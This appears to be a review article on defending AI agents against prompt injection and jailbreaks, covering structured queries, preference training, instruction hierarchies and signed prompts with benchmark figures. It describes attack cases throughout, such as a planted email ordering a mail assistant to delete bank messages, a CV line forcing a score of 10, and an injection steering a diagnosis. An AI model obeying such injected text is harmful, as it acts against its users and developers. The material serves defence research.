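# Defences between users and AI agents: separating authority, hardening the model and repairing it after compromise

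## Users, agents and the three groups of defence

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory or other software through which it can act. Besides producing text, as a plain chatbot does, it can send an email, run a program or delete a file. The text it acts on comes from people who should have very different levels of authority over it: the developer who built the product, the person using it, and strangers whose messages or web pages it opens. Security researchers have built many defences meant to stop any of these people from gaining more authority than they should have. The July 2026 survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the defences between users and agents into three groups: those that make authority explicit, those that harden the model against attack, and those that repair it after it has degraded.

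### One sequence of tokens

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, the word fragments and symbols that software splits text into before the model processes it. The model receives a conversation as a single string, although the screen shows separate messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a software library that runs such models, describes the conversion. The developer's program keeps a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. In one example, the system message is an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the user message is a question about how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. A template joins the two messages, puts a marker before each to show its role, and adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes the reply in pirate speak. The markers are also tokens, and they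 get their meaning only from training. Two models fine-tuned from the same base can therefore use different markers, and a model that receives the wrong ones performs much worse.

The system message in this example is a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is meant to outrank what users write. An agent's sequence also includes earlier turns of the conversation, notes from memory, documents and tool results. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) compares how four request formats from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google package this material. Anthropic's format puts tool results inside user messages, as labelled blocks, while OpenAI's formats give them a separate message type. The paper ranks tool results at the same level in either case, below the user, who ranks below system and developer instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar ranking,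 the "Chain of Command", which gives each instruction an authority level to settle conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users.

A ranking that a model has learned is weaker than one that a machine enforces. David C makes this point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, by comparing language models with databases. Attackers once took over websites by typing database commands into ordinary form fields. The fix was the parameterised query, which passes the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database can never execute the data. A language model has no separate slot for data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this weakness completely. The article calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy",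 after an older computer security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf.

So the model has to infer which text carries authority, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured what it infers from. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text), to tell which role the model assigns to each token. The training material was neutral web text wrapped in the markers of five different roles, so that the probes would learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied a probe to a short conversation about gardening. It gave the model's own reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers, so the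 way the text sounded outweighed its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose with this role confusion, from 2% where it was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Models can also fail for reasons other than misreading an instruction's source. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) read the reasoning that models wrote out before answering and found three kinds of failure. Some models overlooked the higher-ranking instruction, some saw it but ranked it wrongly, and some reached the right decision but still broke the rule in the answer. Models did worse when more exchanges separated the conflicting instructions. In one test, the system prompt required English and a later message asked for French. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT complied with the system prompt 61.7% of the time with one exchange in between, but never with eight. Yet when asked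 only whether the two instructions conflicted, the same model was right almost every time.

### The user-agent boundary

Jing and colleagues call the point where a user's text enters the agent the user-agent boundary, and they define it by whether the agent can keep user content from becoming privileged control. In a well-isolated system, the user's words remain a request, a query or material to work on, and the system's and developer's instructions keep their higher authority. A request may prompt the agent to act, but it may not change the rules under which the agent acts. The boundary fails when content under the user's control starts to steer the agent's internal policy or behaviour.

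The survey has four more boundaries. The agent-tool boundary concerns how the agent accesses external capabilities. The agent-execution boundary concerns the moment when a decision becomes a real action. The agent-agent boundary covers messages between agents, and the system-environment boundary covers what the agent reads from the outside world, such as web pages, documents and emails.

To assign an attack to a boundary, the paper gives each interface *i* a contract, Γᵢ = (Tᵢ, Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Sᵢ), which sets the trust, authority, capability and stored state that may pass through it. Text that crosses an interface violates the contract only if it gains more of any of these than the contract allows. Many attacks violate several contracts in turn, and the paper classifies them by the first contract violated, though it concedes that this takes judgement.

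### A mail assistant under two attacks

Suppose a company gives its staff a mail assistant that can read, summarise and delete messages in a shared mailbox. Under the system prompt, the assistant may delete a message only if a staff member asks it to and the message is not part of an open fraud inquiry.

In the first version of the example, a stranger sends an email containing an instruction to delete every email from the company's bank. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the instruction, treats it as an order and deletes the messages. The employee has done nothing wrong and may not notice for days. Anthropic describes a similar case in its September 2026 system card (the report of test results that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Fable 5.1, where the email contains an instruction to forward messages instead of deleting them. The attacker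 in that case doesn't need to pick a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises it.

In the second version, the mail is harmless and the user is hostile. An employee under investigation asks the assistant to delete the evidence. The model's provider has trained it to refuse such requests, so the employee words this one in a way that gets round the training.

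In a prompt injection, the model obeys text supplied as data as if it were an authorised instruction. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a safety-trained model does what it was trained to refuse. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by which parties are trusted. A jailbreak involves a trusted model provider and an untrusted user who tries to defeat the provider's safety goals. A prompt injection involves a trusted provider, a trusted application developer and an untrusted source of data. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction by rank. In a jailbreak, the user's text overrides the system's instructions, and in a prompt injection, a tool's output overrides the user's instructions.

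The difference matters in practice because an injected instruction can be harmless on its own. Chen and colleagues imagine a program that scores job applications from 1 to 10, and an applicant whose CV contains a hidden line telling the model to print 10. Safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse to print a number, or to refuse to delete an email, which users routinely ask mail assistants to do. A filter that looks for harmful requests could therefore catch the hostile employee but miss an instruction injected through an email.

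Sources do not always use these terms this way. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls malicious text typed by the user "direct" prompt injection and the email case "indirect". Chen and colleagues often call the untrusted data source "the user", because in the applications they had in mind the user supplied the document and the developer supplied the instruction. The survey is also somewhat inconsistent. Under its own rule, the hostile email first breaks the system-environment boundary and only the hostile employee breaks the user-agent boundary. Yet it lists StruQ, which protects against the hostile email, among the user-agent defences, so a defence on that list may offer no protection against a hostile user.

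Whether a piece of text is an instruction depends on what someone with authority has asked for. Kariyappa and Suh illustrate this with an email asking when a company's next model will be released. If the user has asked for a summary of new mail, the question is content to report. If the user has asked the assistant to answer new mail, the same email calls for a reply, which may conflict with a system prompt that forbids sharing project details with outsiders. A mail assistant that ignored every request in an email would be safe from the first attack but of little use for answering mail.

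### What the three groups do

The first group in the survey separates authority explicitly, so that the model no longer has to infer it from tone. Jing and colleagues place three techniques here. Structured queries put instructions and data into separate channels. Signed prompts mark the instructions that come from an authorised person. Interfaces built on a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one purpose, let a developer specify what the agent may do. In the mail assistant's case, these techniques aim to stop it from obeying a line inside an email, however commanding the line sounds. The hostile employee is harder to stop this way, because that person is entitled to give the assistant orders. Separation helps there only if it also limits what those orders can achieve.

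Hardening strengthens the model, or the checks on its input and output, before an attack succeeds. The survey's examples include safety classifiers, which screen requests and answers, and smoothing, which compares the model's responses to several altered copies of a request. The survey presents this group mainly as a defence against jailbreaks, so it applies most directly to the hostile employee.

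Repair begins after a model has degraded. Unlearning tries to remove harmful knowledge, model editing changes selected weights, and refusal-boundary control adjusts which requests the model declines.

### How researchers score a defence

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. It means little without a count of over-refusals, the harmless requests that a system declines or blocks. A mail assistant that never deletes anything has an attack success rate of zero for deletion, but it also fails users who want to delete their mail. Anthropic tested its coding agent on 61 malicious prompts and 61 permitted ones, some of them sensitive, with ten runs of each. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Claude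 Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests, 83.6%, but helped with more of the permitted ones, 99.7%.

The choice of attacks matters even more. A fixed test replays a list of old attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs attacks against it, usually over many rounds of trial and error. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a joint test by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, bypassed 12 published defences. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. The researchers argue that evaluators should assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, as is normal elsewhere in computer security. A defence that passes such a test may still fail against attacks that nobody tried.

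The gap also appears when the model and the defence stay the same. A monitoring step that Kariyappa and Suh added to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 cut its violations by 86% under fixed attacks, but by only 45% under adaptive ones.

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 show how much an attacker's chance of success can grow with repeated attempts. On a fixed benchmark of 1,804 attacks, which the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. Even a 0.1% success rate matters when an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. In a separate adaptive test on coding tasks, Gray Swan's attack program had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's additional injection detectors switched off, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and 31 of the 40 scenarios had at least one successful attack. If every attempt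 had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For these numbers that is practically 1, so attacks should have succeeded in all 40 scenarios. They failed in nine, so the weakness must be concentrated in particular situations, and the average is a poor guide to the risk in any one of them.

The two tests used different tasks, so adaptation does not explain all of the difference in their results. Anthropic also thinks the second test favours the attacker, because real attackers seldom know the target system in advance and risk detection with each attempt. However, Gray Swan trained its program against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on Fable 5.1, so an attacker who could practise on that model might do better.

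### Momentary and persistent compromise

Most of these scores concern a compromise that ends with the answer or the task. The assistant deletes the bank's messages, but the next session starts clean. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by how long they last: within a single run of the model, within one session, across sessions through stored memory, or in the weights and training data. The last two kinds can continue long after the attacker has left. If the hostile email gets the assistant to store a note that staff want the bank's messages deleted, the assistant may keep deleting them for weeks after somebody has removed the email. Harmful fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) can do comparable damage to the model itself.

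The third group of defences repairs lasting damage of this kind, and the repair needed depends on where the damage is. Deleting a false note from memory and changing corrupted weights are separate repairs, and neither can replace the other. This group also has the least measurement behind it. Among the 116 papers that Chu reviewed, which run to April 2026, no benchmark tested attacks that persist across sessions or in the weights.

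## Structured queries: separate channels for instructions and data

A structured query separates a language model's input into an instruction, which the model should follow, and data, which it should only process. Chen and colleagues proposed the idea in StruQ (USENIX Security 2025) to address the old engineering problem of sending control signals and data over the same channel. Early telephone exchanges sent control signals over the line that carried callers' voices. A tone of 2,600 hertz signalled that a caller had hung up, and a man known as Captain Crunch found that he could make free calls by blowing a toy whistle of that pitch into the handset. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel.

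Databases solved a similar problem with parameterised queries, also called prepared statements, and Chen and colleagues wanted the same kind of interface for language models. A developer would pass the instruction as one argument and the email or document as another, and no wording in the second could turn it into an instruction. StruQ tries to achieve this with a front end that encodes the query so that the two parts stay distinguishable, and a model trained to follow only the instruction part.

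### Encoding a query

The format that StruQ adapts marks each part of a query with three hash signs, a word such as "instruction" or "input", and a colon. Anyone can type those characters, so an attacker can make part of an email look like a new instruction from the developer. StruQ replaces them with reserved tokens, which are extra entries in the model's vocabulary that ordinary text never produces. One token stands for the hash signs, one for the colon, and one for each of the three label words.

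| Part of the query | Before encoding | After encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the instruction | Hash signs, the word "instruction" and a colon, all as typed text | Three reserved tokens |
| Instruction | "Is this email trying to sell me something? Answer yes or no." | Unchanged |
| Start of the data | Hash signs, the word "input" and a colon, all as typed text | Three reserved tokens |
| Data | An email to Jim proposing a chat about a company's products | Unchanged, unless the filter deletes something |
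| Start of the answer | Hash signs, the word "response" and a colon, all as typed text | Three reserved tokens |

The reserved tokens have written names, and an attacker who got those names into the data could obtain the real tokens. The front end therefore deletes the names from the data before assembling the query. It also deletes double hash signs, because the researchers found that the model still reacted to them somewhat. The filter repeats until nothing changes, since deleting one string can join the text on either side into another string that must be deleted.

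Imitations with a typo or different capitals can still get through. Chen and colleagues tested nine such variations on the old typed markers. The variations worked between 61% and 93% of the time on undefended models, but at most 1% of the time on StruQ models, which had learned to respond to the reserved tokens instead.

### Training the model to respect the markers

Chen and colleagues gave each reserved token the same initial embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model) as the text it replaced, because their fine-tuning was too short for the model to learn one from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model on an altered version of a public collection of instructions and answers. Half of the examples stayed clean, to keep the model useful. In a quarter, the data ended with a stray instruction taken from another example. In the last quarter, fake delimiters and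 a made-up answer came before the stray instruction, so that one exchange seemed to have ended and another begun. The correct answer was always a response to the real instruction, never to a stray one.

The stray instructions came from the same collection as the real ones, so the model could not tell them apart by content and had to rely on position. BIPIA, a defence developed by another team at about the same time, also used special delimiters but trained on injections of a different kind from its ordinary instructions. In the StruQ team's tests, a simple attack still succeeded against BIPIA 54% of the time, and the model's usefulness score fell from 53.9% to 26.0%. The StruQ team suspects that the BIPIA model partly learned to ignore a type of instruction, when it should have learned to ignore any instruction in the data.

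The StruQ paper tested the defence on two open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, with 208 queries that included data. Each injection told the model to print a fixed phrase and came at the end of the data, where it was most likely to succeed. The best hand-written attack succeeded 96% of the time on the undefended models, while no hand-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on the StruQ models. Telling Llama to disregard instructions in the data only reduced the 96% to 83%, and adding a reminder of the real task after the data reduced it to 39%.

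The training had little effect on answer quality. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Llama won 67.2% of comparisons without StruQ and 67.6% with it. Mistral went from 80.0% to 78.7%. The standard error is 0.7 points, so Llama's change is noise and Mistral's is borderline statistically significant.

Two attacks that use automated search to find an effective wording succeeded far more often than the hand-written ones. Tree-of-Attacks with Pruning, in which a second language model writes and revises the injection, succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which needs white-box access (the ability to read the model's weights and internal computations), succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. Both take more than 100 times as much computing as the hand-written attacks. Chen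 and colleagues think they succeed because the search fits each injection to the task at hand, whereas the stray instructions used in training had nothing to do with the task.

StruQ also requires the developer to know in advance which text is data, as in a program that screens CVs. Chen and colleagues concede that it doesn't suit open-ended chat, because few people would be happy to label each part of their messages as instruction or data. Hostile users are also outside its scope, because their requests would arrive in the instruction part.

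Jatmo, a 2023 defence by some of the same researchers, fine-tunes a base model for a single task instead of using markers. A base model can continue text but has not learned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned model receives only data and never learns to follow instructions in general, so it is unlikely to follow injected ones. Attack success fell below 1%. Because every task needs its own model, Jatmo is unsuitable for an agent that has to handle requests its developer did not foresee.

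### More than two levels of authority

An agent reads text from more than two kinds of source. The instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, extends the separation to several ranks, and OpenAI soon used it in a commercial model, GPT-4o mini. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the current order as system, developer, user and tool, and defines the rule with sets. Let B₀ contain every possible response, and let Cᵢ contain the responses that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th role, counting down from the highest. Then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't. A lower-ranked instruction narrows the choice of response if it is compatible with everything above it, and otherwise the model ignores it.

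This rule covers the hostile employee as well as the hostile email. The mail assistant's system prompt forbids deleting messages that belong to an open fraud inquiry, so the model ignores an employee's request to delete them. The email is a less obvious case. Read literally, the rule allows an instruction in a tool result whenever no higher-ranking instruction forbids it, and deleting the bank's messages is compatible with summarising the morning's mail. A line in the system prompt blocks the email's instruction by allowing deletion only when a staff member asks for it. StruQ is stricter because it gives instructions in the data no authority.

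Guo and colleagues found this behaviour hard to train. A model can fail a test because the task is difficult rather than because it ranked the instructions wrongly, and it can score well by refusing anything that looks suspicious. They therefore used very simple tasks, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, which a short program can mark. A separate attacker model wrote the conflicting lower-ranking message, tested it on the current version of the model being trained and revised it over several rounds. They also included tasks that looked forbidden but had no real conflict, and counted a refusal on these as a failure.

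GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1% after this training. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of fixed prompt injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on a public set, CyberSecEval 2. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. The model also became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%. When the researchers left out the tasks that penalise refusals, robustness rose slightly further, but average helpfulness on the safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

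The most demanding test used 127 paid workers, who could refine their attacks over many attempts. They usually competed for a bounty of $510 on each combination of system and task type. They broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained one on 11.7%. Having the same model review its answer for violations reduced this to 7.1%. An attacker model trained against the finished defender also improved steadily, so the defender lost some of its initial robustness.

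### Training on the wrong answer as well

Sizhe Chen, StruQ's first author, also led its main academic successors. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traced StruQ's weakness to its training objective, which only raises the probability of the right answer. In a classifier with a few categories, making the right one more likely makes the wrong ones less likely. But a language model can produce a vast number of texts, so training can make the right answer more likely without making the model much less likely to obey the injection.

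SecAlign therefore shows the model both answers. In the paper's example, the instruction asks for a Python function, the data says that the function should determine whether a number is prime, and a stray question at the end of the data asks whether dinosaurs exist. The wanted answer is the code, and the unwanted answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Both come from the original collection of examples, so nobody has to label anything by hand. Training then uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for teaching a model which of two answers people prefer. It minimises

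L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here *x* is the query with the injection, y₊ is the wanted answer and y₋ is the unwanted one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the differences count. The loss falls as training makes the wanted answer more likely relative to the unwanted one. Dividing by π₀ discourages large changes to the model, which helps it stay useful.

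In the SecAlign tests, the strongest attack succeeded against SecAlign 1% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 8% on Llama3-8B-Instruct, compared with 27% and 45% against StruQ. A simple attack succeeded 1% of the time against GPT-4o mini, which uses an instruction hierarchy, but the researchers could not run the stronger attacks on it because they could only reach it through OpenAI's interface. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) later reached success rates of up to about 70% against StruQ and SecAlign with white-box attacks.

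SecAlign could also make a model much worse at agent tasks, a problem that short question-and-answer tests did not reveal. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and tested the result on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks that require tools. The share of tasks completed without any attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. They found that SecAlign's training always put the stray instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction it saw. In an agent with a long system prompt, that is often the user's request. When asked to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust a rent payment, a model trained this way returned an empty answer.

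Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the stray instructions at the beginning of the data. It also takes both training answers from the model itself before fine-tuning, so that training doesn't also teach it another model's style. With the model's own answers in both cases, varying the position raised the AgentDojo completion rate from 15.5% to 84.5%. That is better than the undefended model, but the researchers say the gain is peculiar to Llama-3.3-70B, which tended to repeat tool calls or fail to make them. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. The model also became better at rewording imperative sentences without carrying them out, succeeding 78.9% of the time, against 19.8% for the undefended model.

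These defences change the model for everyone who uses it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that a developer can switch on and off. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses StruQ's training to find embeddings for five new tokens, about 20,000 numbers. The model resists injections when these tokens are placed in front of a query, and otherwise behaves exactly as before. On a benchmark of more than 31,000 hand-written attacks, the average success rate across four models was 0.24%. Retrained models had a similar rate, while defences that only add wording to the prompt stayed above 11%. Optimised attacks still succeeded 48.8% of the time, down from 95.2%.

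### Training against attacks that adapt

By 2026 this line of work had nearly eliminated simple injections but had made little progress against persistent attackers. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) reports that the strongest adaptive attacks succeed against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time.

One problem is that the formula's π₀ terms measure progress relative to the undefended model's reaction to the same injected query. If the injection fools that model badly, the unwanted answer starts out very likely, and a modest improvement is enough to satisfy the loss. SecPO (Secure Preference Optimization) replaces π₀(y|x) with π₀(y|x′), where x′ is the same query without the injection. The undefended model is a good guide to how a secure model should respond to x′, because x′ contains nothing to resist. For each example, the change affects the size of the training step but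 not its direction, with larger steps for the examples in which the injection had swayed the undefended model most.

The other reason is that Meta-SecAlign trained only on crude, fixed injections. SecPO attacks the model throughout its training. For each example, one commercial model proposes eight injections in each of 30 rounds, and another scores the results. The model in training then learns from the best of the 240. Training a model with eight billion parameters this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. The researchers reused the resulting injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in seven hours on eight processors.

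| Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attack succeeds | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive attack succeeds within 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, a set of strong fixed attacks, succeeds | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

Meta-SecAlign appears to defend very well against the fixed AgentDojo attack but hardly at all against the adaptive one. In the 80 adaptive test cases, attacks succeeded 65 times against the undefended model, 63 times against Meta-SecAlign and seven times against SecPO. The test used a different search method from SecPO's training, so the model is less likely to have merely memorised one style of attack.

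SecPO's results apply under narrower conditions than the table suggests. The researchers switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and in the AgentDojo runs they repeated the user's request as an additional safeguard. They assume that the agent knows which text is untrusted, and they exclude cases where it should follow an instruction in the data because the user's request calls for it. A mail assistant that answers customers' requests routinely has to do this. They also exclude hostile users, as StruQ did.

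Commercial models give a rough comparison, since their makers combine training with other safeguards they don't disclose. In the DTaP tests, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 8.1% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the two models ran in different agent software. Protection also varies with the kind of task, so a developer who uses a commercial model to process documents can't rely on its results in agent tests. In the Meta-SecAlign tests, injections worked on GPT-5 0.2% of the time in AgentDojo but 52.6% in SEP, a benchmark of ordinary text tasks. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 2.3% and 74.6%.

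### How far the database analogy holds

StruQ's front end resembles a prepared statement. The filter and the reserved tokens are ordinary code, and if that code is correct, an attacker who controls only the data cannot produce a genuine marker. But unlike a database, the language model that receives the query does not enforce the separation; it has only learned to give the marker weight. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an optimised attack, succeeded against StruQ more than half the time even though the filter kept genuine markers out of the data. Ye and colleagues found evidence of the same weakness: how a passage sounds can outweigh its label.

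This is why David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers the comparison with databases dangerous. Developers who believe it may expect a complete fix and build accordingly. He describes training a model to put instructions above data, or highlighting the data for it, as attempts to "overlay" the distinction on a technology that lacks it. These methods can make attacks harder, and he doesn't reject them, but he advises developers to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and to watch for failed tool calls, which may be an attacker's early attempts. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may not be suitable for it. He fears a repeat of the decade or so of website break-ins that came before better defaults made database injection rare.

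Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, turn the criticism into a formal argument. By their definition, a system separates commands from data only if it meets three conditions. An authenticated channel, rather than the wording, must determine which text is a command. The system must be able to check this before anything runs. Text classed as data must never trigger an operation reserved for commands. They argue that a model cannot meet these conditions if it receives everything in one stream of tokens and classifies it by content alone. The attacker can write in that same stream, so whatever rule the model has learned, there will be some data that it has a nonzero probability of treating as a command.

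The proof is only a sketch, and it largely assumes its key step, that every learned rule has inputs that fool it. It also does not fit StruQ exactly. Bhattarai and Vu object that attackers can imitate role markers, but StruQ's filter keeps genuine markers out of the data, so StruQ arguably meets the first condition. It fails the third, because nothing prevents the model from acting on text that the front end has correctly marked as data. The conclusion therefore still holds, and the experiments support it. Attack success rates in this line of work have fallen a long way, but none has reached zero under adaptive attack.

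The argument for learned separation is that it lowers the risk with little computation. A retrained model such as Meta-SecAlign needs no extra computation when it runs, and SecPO's seven hours of training cut successful adaptive attacks on AgentDojo by about nine-tenths. Bhattarai and Vu accept that training can reduce attack rates, but they argue that a 5% success rate is not safe enough when one success can leak a password. They want a program outside the model to approve each action, as in later designs for agents.

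Such a program only controls which actions the agent may take, however, and Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that an authorised action can still do harm. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, note that even the strongest guarantees of this kind don't stop the model from confusing instructions with data. In one DTaP case from the SecPO tests, the agent's task was to diagnose a patient, and the injected text asked for a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The Meta-SecAlign model gave one, while the SecPO model gave the right answer. A check on permitted actions would have passed both, because giving a diagnosis was the agent's job. Across 481 cases with injections this close to the real task, the attack succeeded 55.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 12.3% against SecPO.

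## Signed prompts: marking which instructions are authorised

Signed prompts mark an instruction as coming from an authorised person, whereas delimiter training teaches a model to go by where text sits in a query. If nobody else can produce the mark, it distinguishes an employee's "delete" from a stranger's. In the earliest design, the mark was a secret word that the model had to recognise. Later designs use cryptographic signatures, which ordinary software checks.

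### A secret word for "delete"

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) uses the example of an assistant asked to summarise an email in which a stranger has planted an instruction to delete all emails. Before the model sees the authorised user's prompt, an encoder replaces any word for "delete" with "toeowx", a string that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. "Please delete this file" becomes "Please toeowx this file". The email doesn't pass through the encoder, so its "delete" is unchanged. Suo adjusted the model to issue the real deletion command only for "toeowx". For a plain "delete", the model outputs an invalid command, which the program that carries out commands treats as an error.

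Suo used GPT-4 with a suitable prompt as the encoder. A simple search-and-replace would not be enough, because people can ask for a deletion in any language or just say that they don't want to see a file any more. GPT-4 encoded all the direct requests, which were in several languages, all the reworded ones, and 96.67% of those that only implied a deletion.

Suo built one receiving model by giving GPT-4 instructions and another by fine-tuning ChatGLM-6B, a small open model. Neither issued the deletion command in response to any of the unsigned attacks. GPT-4 also followed every signed command. The fine-tuned model followed all the reworded and implied signed commands, but only 86.67% of the direct ones and 73.34% of the multilingual ones. Suo suggests that insufficient fine-tuning may be the cause.

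"Toeowx" is a shared secret word, not a cryptographic signature, despite the method's name. Software computes a cryptographic signature from the message, so it differs for each message and becomes invalid if anyone changes a character. "Toeowx" is the same in every message, like a password, and anyone who learns it can use it. Suo assumes that it doesn't leak, and suggests giving each user a separate set of words. But the GPT-4 version needs the word explained in its prompt, and Jing and colleagues list the leaking of system instructions among the early successes of prompt injection. The word also authenticates only the verb. In "toeowx this file", an email could still mislead the model about which file the user means.

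Suo tested only one command and did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it. In the StruQ paper, Chen and colleagues objected that Suo had not developed or evaluated a full defence that accepts arbitrary prompts, so the method's effectiveness is unclear. This is a serious gap, because a developer would have to list every sensitive action in advance, and some attacks don't use one. For example, the job applicant whose CV tells the model to print 10 doesn't use a command that a developer would think to sign. Later that year, *FATH* (2024) moved the authentication from single command words to the format of the whole prompt, using a template with hash-based tags.

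### Fences with real signatures

A digital signature uses two matching keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. Software reduces the message to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, and then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but making a new signature requires the private key.

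Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, signs each segment of a prompt in this way. A "fence" around the segment contains its content C and its metadata M, which give the type of text, a trust rating and, optionally, the source and time. The signature is

σ = Sign(SK, H(C ‖ M))

where SK is the private key, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two texts. Since the signature covers the metadata too, an attacker cannot take a signed segment and relabel it as trusted.

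A gateway, an ordinary program between the application and the model, recomputes each hash and checks the signatures. If any check fails, it rejects the whole prompt. The model cannot check signatures itself, and the gateway may remove them before passing the prompt on. The model does have to respect the ratings, but no current model is trained to do this, so Peh put instructions in front of the prompt telling the model to obey only trusted segments and treat untrusted ones as data.

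In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated restaurant reviews from 1 to 5. Half of the reviews contained a fake system note with an instruction to give a rating of 100. Without fences, the note worked 141 times out of 150 on Claude and 119 out of 150 on Gemini, or 260 out of 300 in all. With fences and the added instructions, it worked 0 times out of 300. Creating and checking the fences took 2.24 milliseconds per request, about 0.04% of the running time.

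This doesn't show that the signatures helped. Peh compared a bare prompt with one that had both signed fences and instructions to respect them, but did not test the same labels and instructions without signatures. None of the 300 injections tampered with the fences, so the gateway had nothing to reject, and a model cannot tell a valid signature from random characters. The labels and instructions probably account for the whole improvement, and unsigned tags might have worked just as well. It is also unclear how reliably models follow such instructions. In the StruQ tests, a warning to disregard instructions in the data made little difference to Llama-7B. Newer models may follow such warnings better, but Peh tested only one fixed kind of attack. Peh calls the result a proof of concept and thinks that consistent enforcement will need models trained on fences.

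The signatures are meant to stop forged fences. Peh tested this once, with a review containing a fake trusted fence and an invalid signature, and the gateway rejected the prompt. One trial is enough to show that the code runs, since the mathematics of signatures prevents forgery as long as the key stays secret. StruQ's filter also stops fake markers from working, by deleting them from the data. The advantage of a signature is that it stays with the text, so a program can store a signed document and check it again months later. But because the gateway rejects whole prompts, a stranger could send an email with a broken fence and stop the mail assistant from summarising anything else in the same prompt. Peh treats such attacks as out of scope.

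The ratings also work better for a program that scores reviews than for an agent. Peh suggests rating text from authenticated users as "partially trusted", which would include an employee's request to delete a message. But the added instructions let the model act only on trusted text, and the experiment did not use the middle rating.

### Instructions that an agent writes for itself

An agent usually splits a task into steps and writes a new prompt for each. For example, a request to analyse quarterly sales may lead to a prompt to search a particular report for revenue figures. If the report contains an injection, the next prompt may be a request for passwords that looks like another step in the same task. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) therefore proposes signing the derived prompts as well and recording where each came from.

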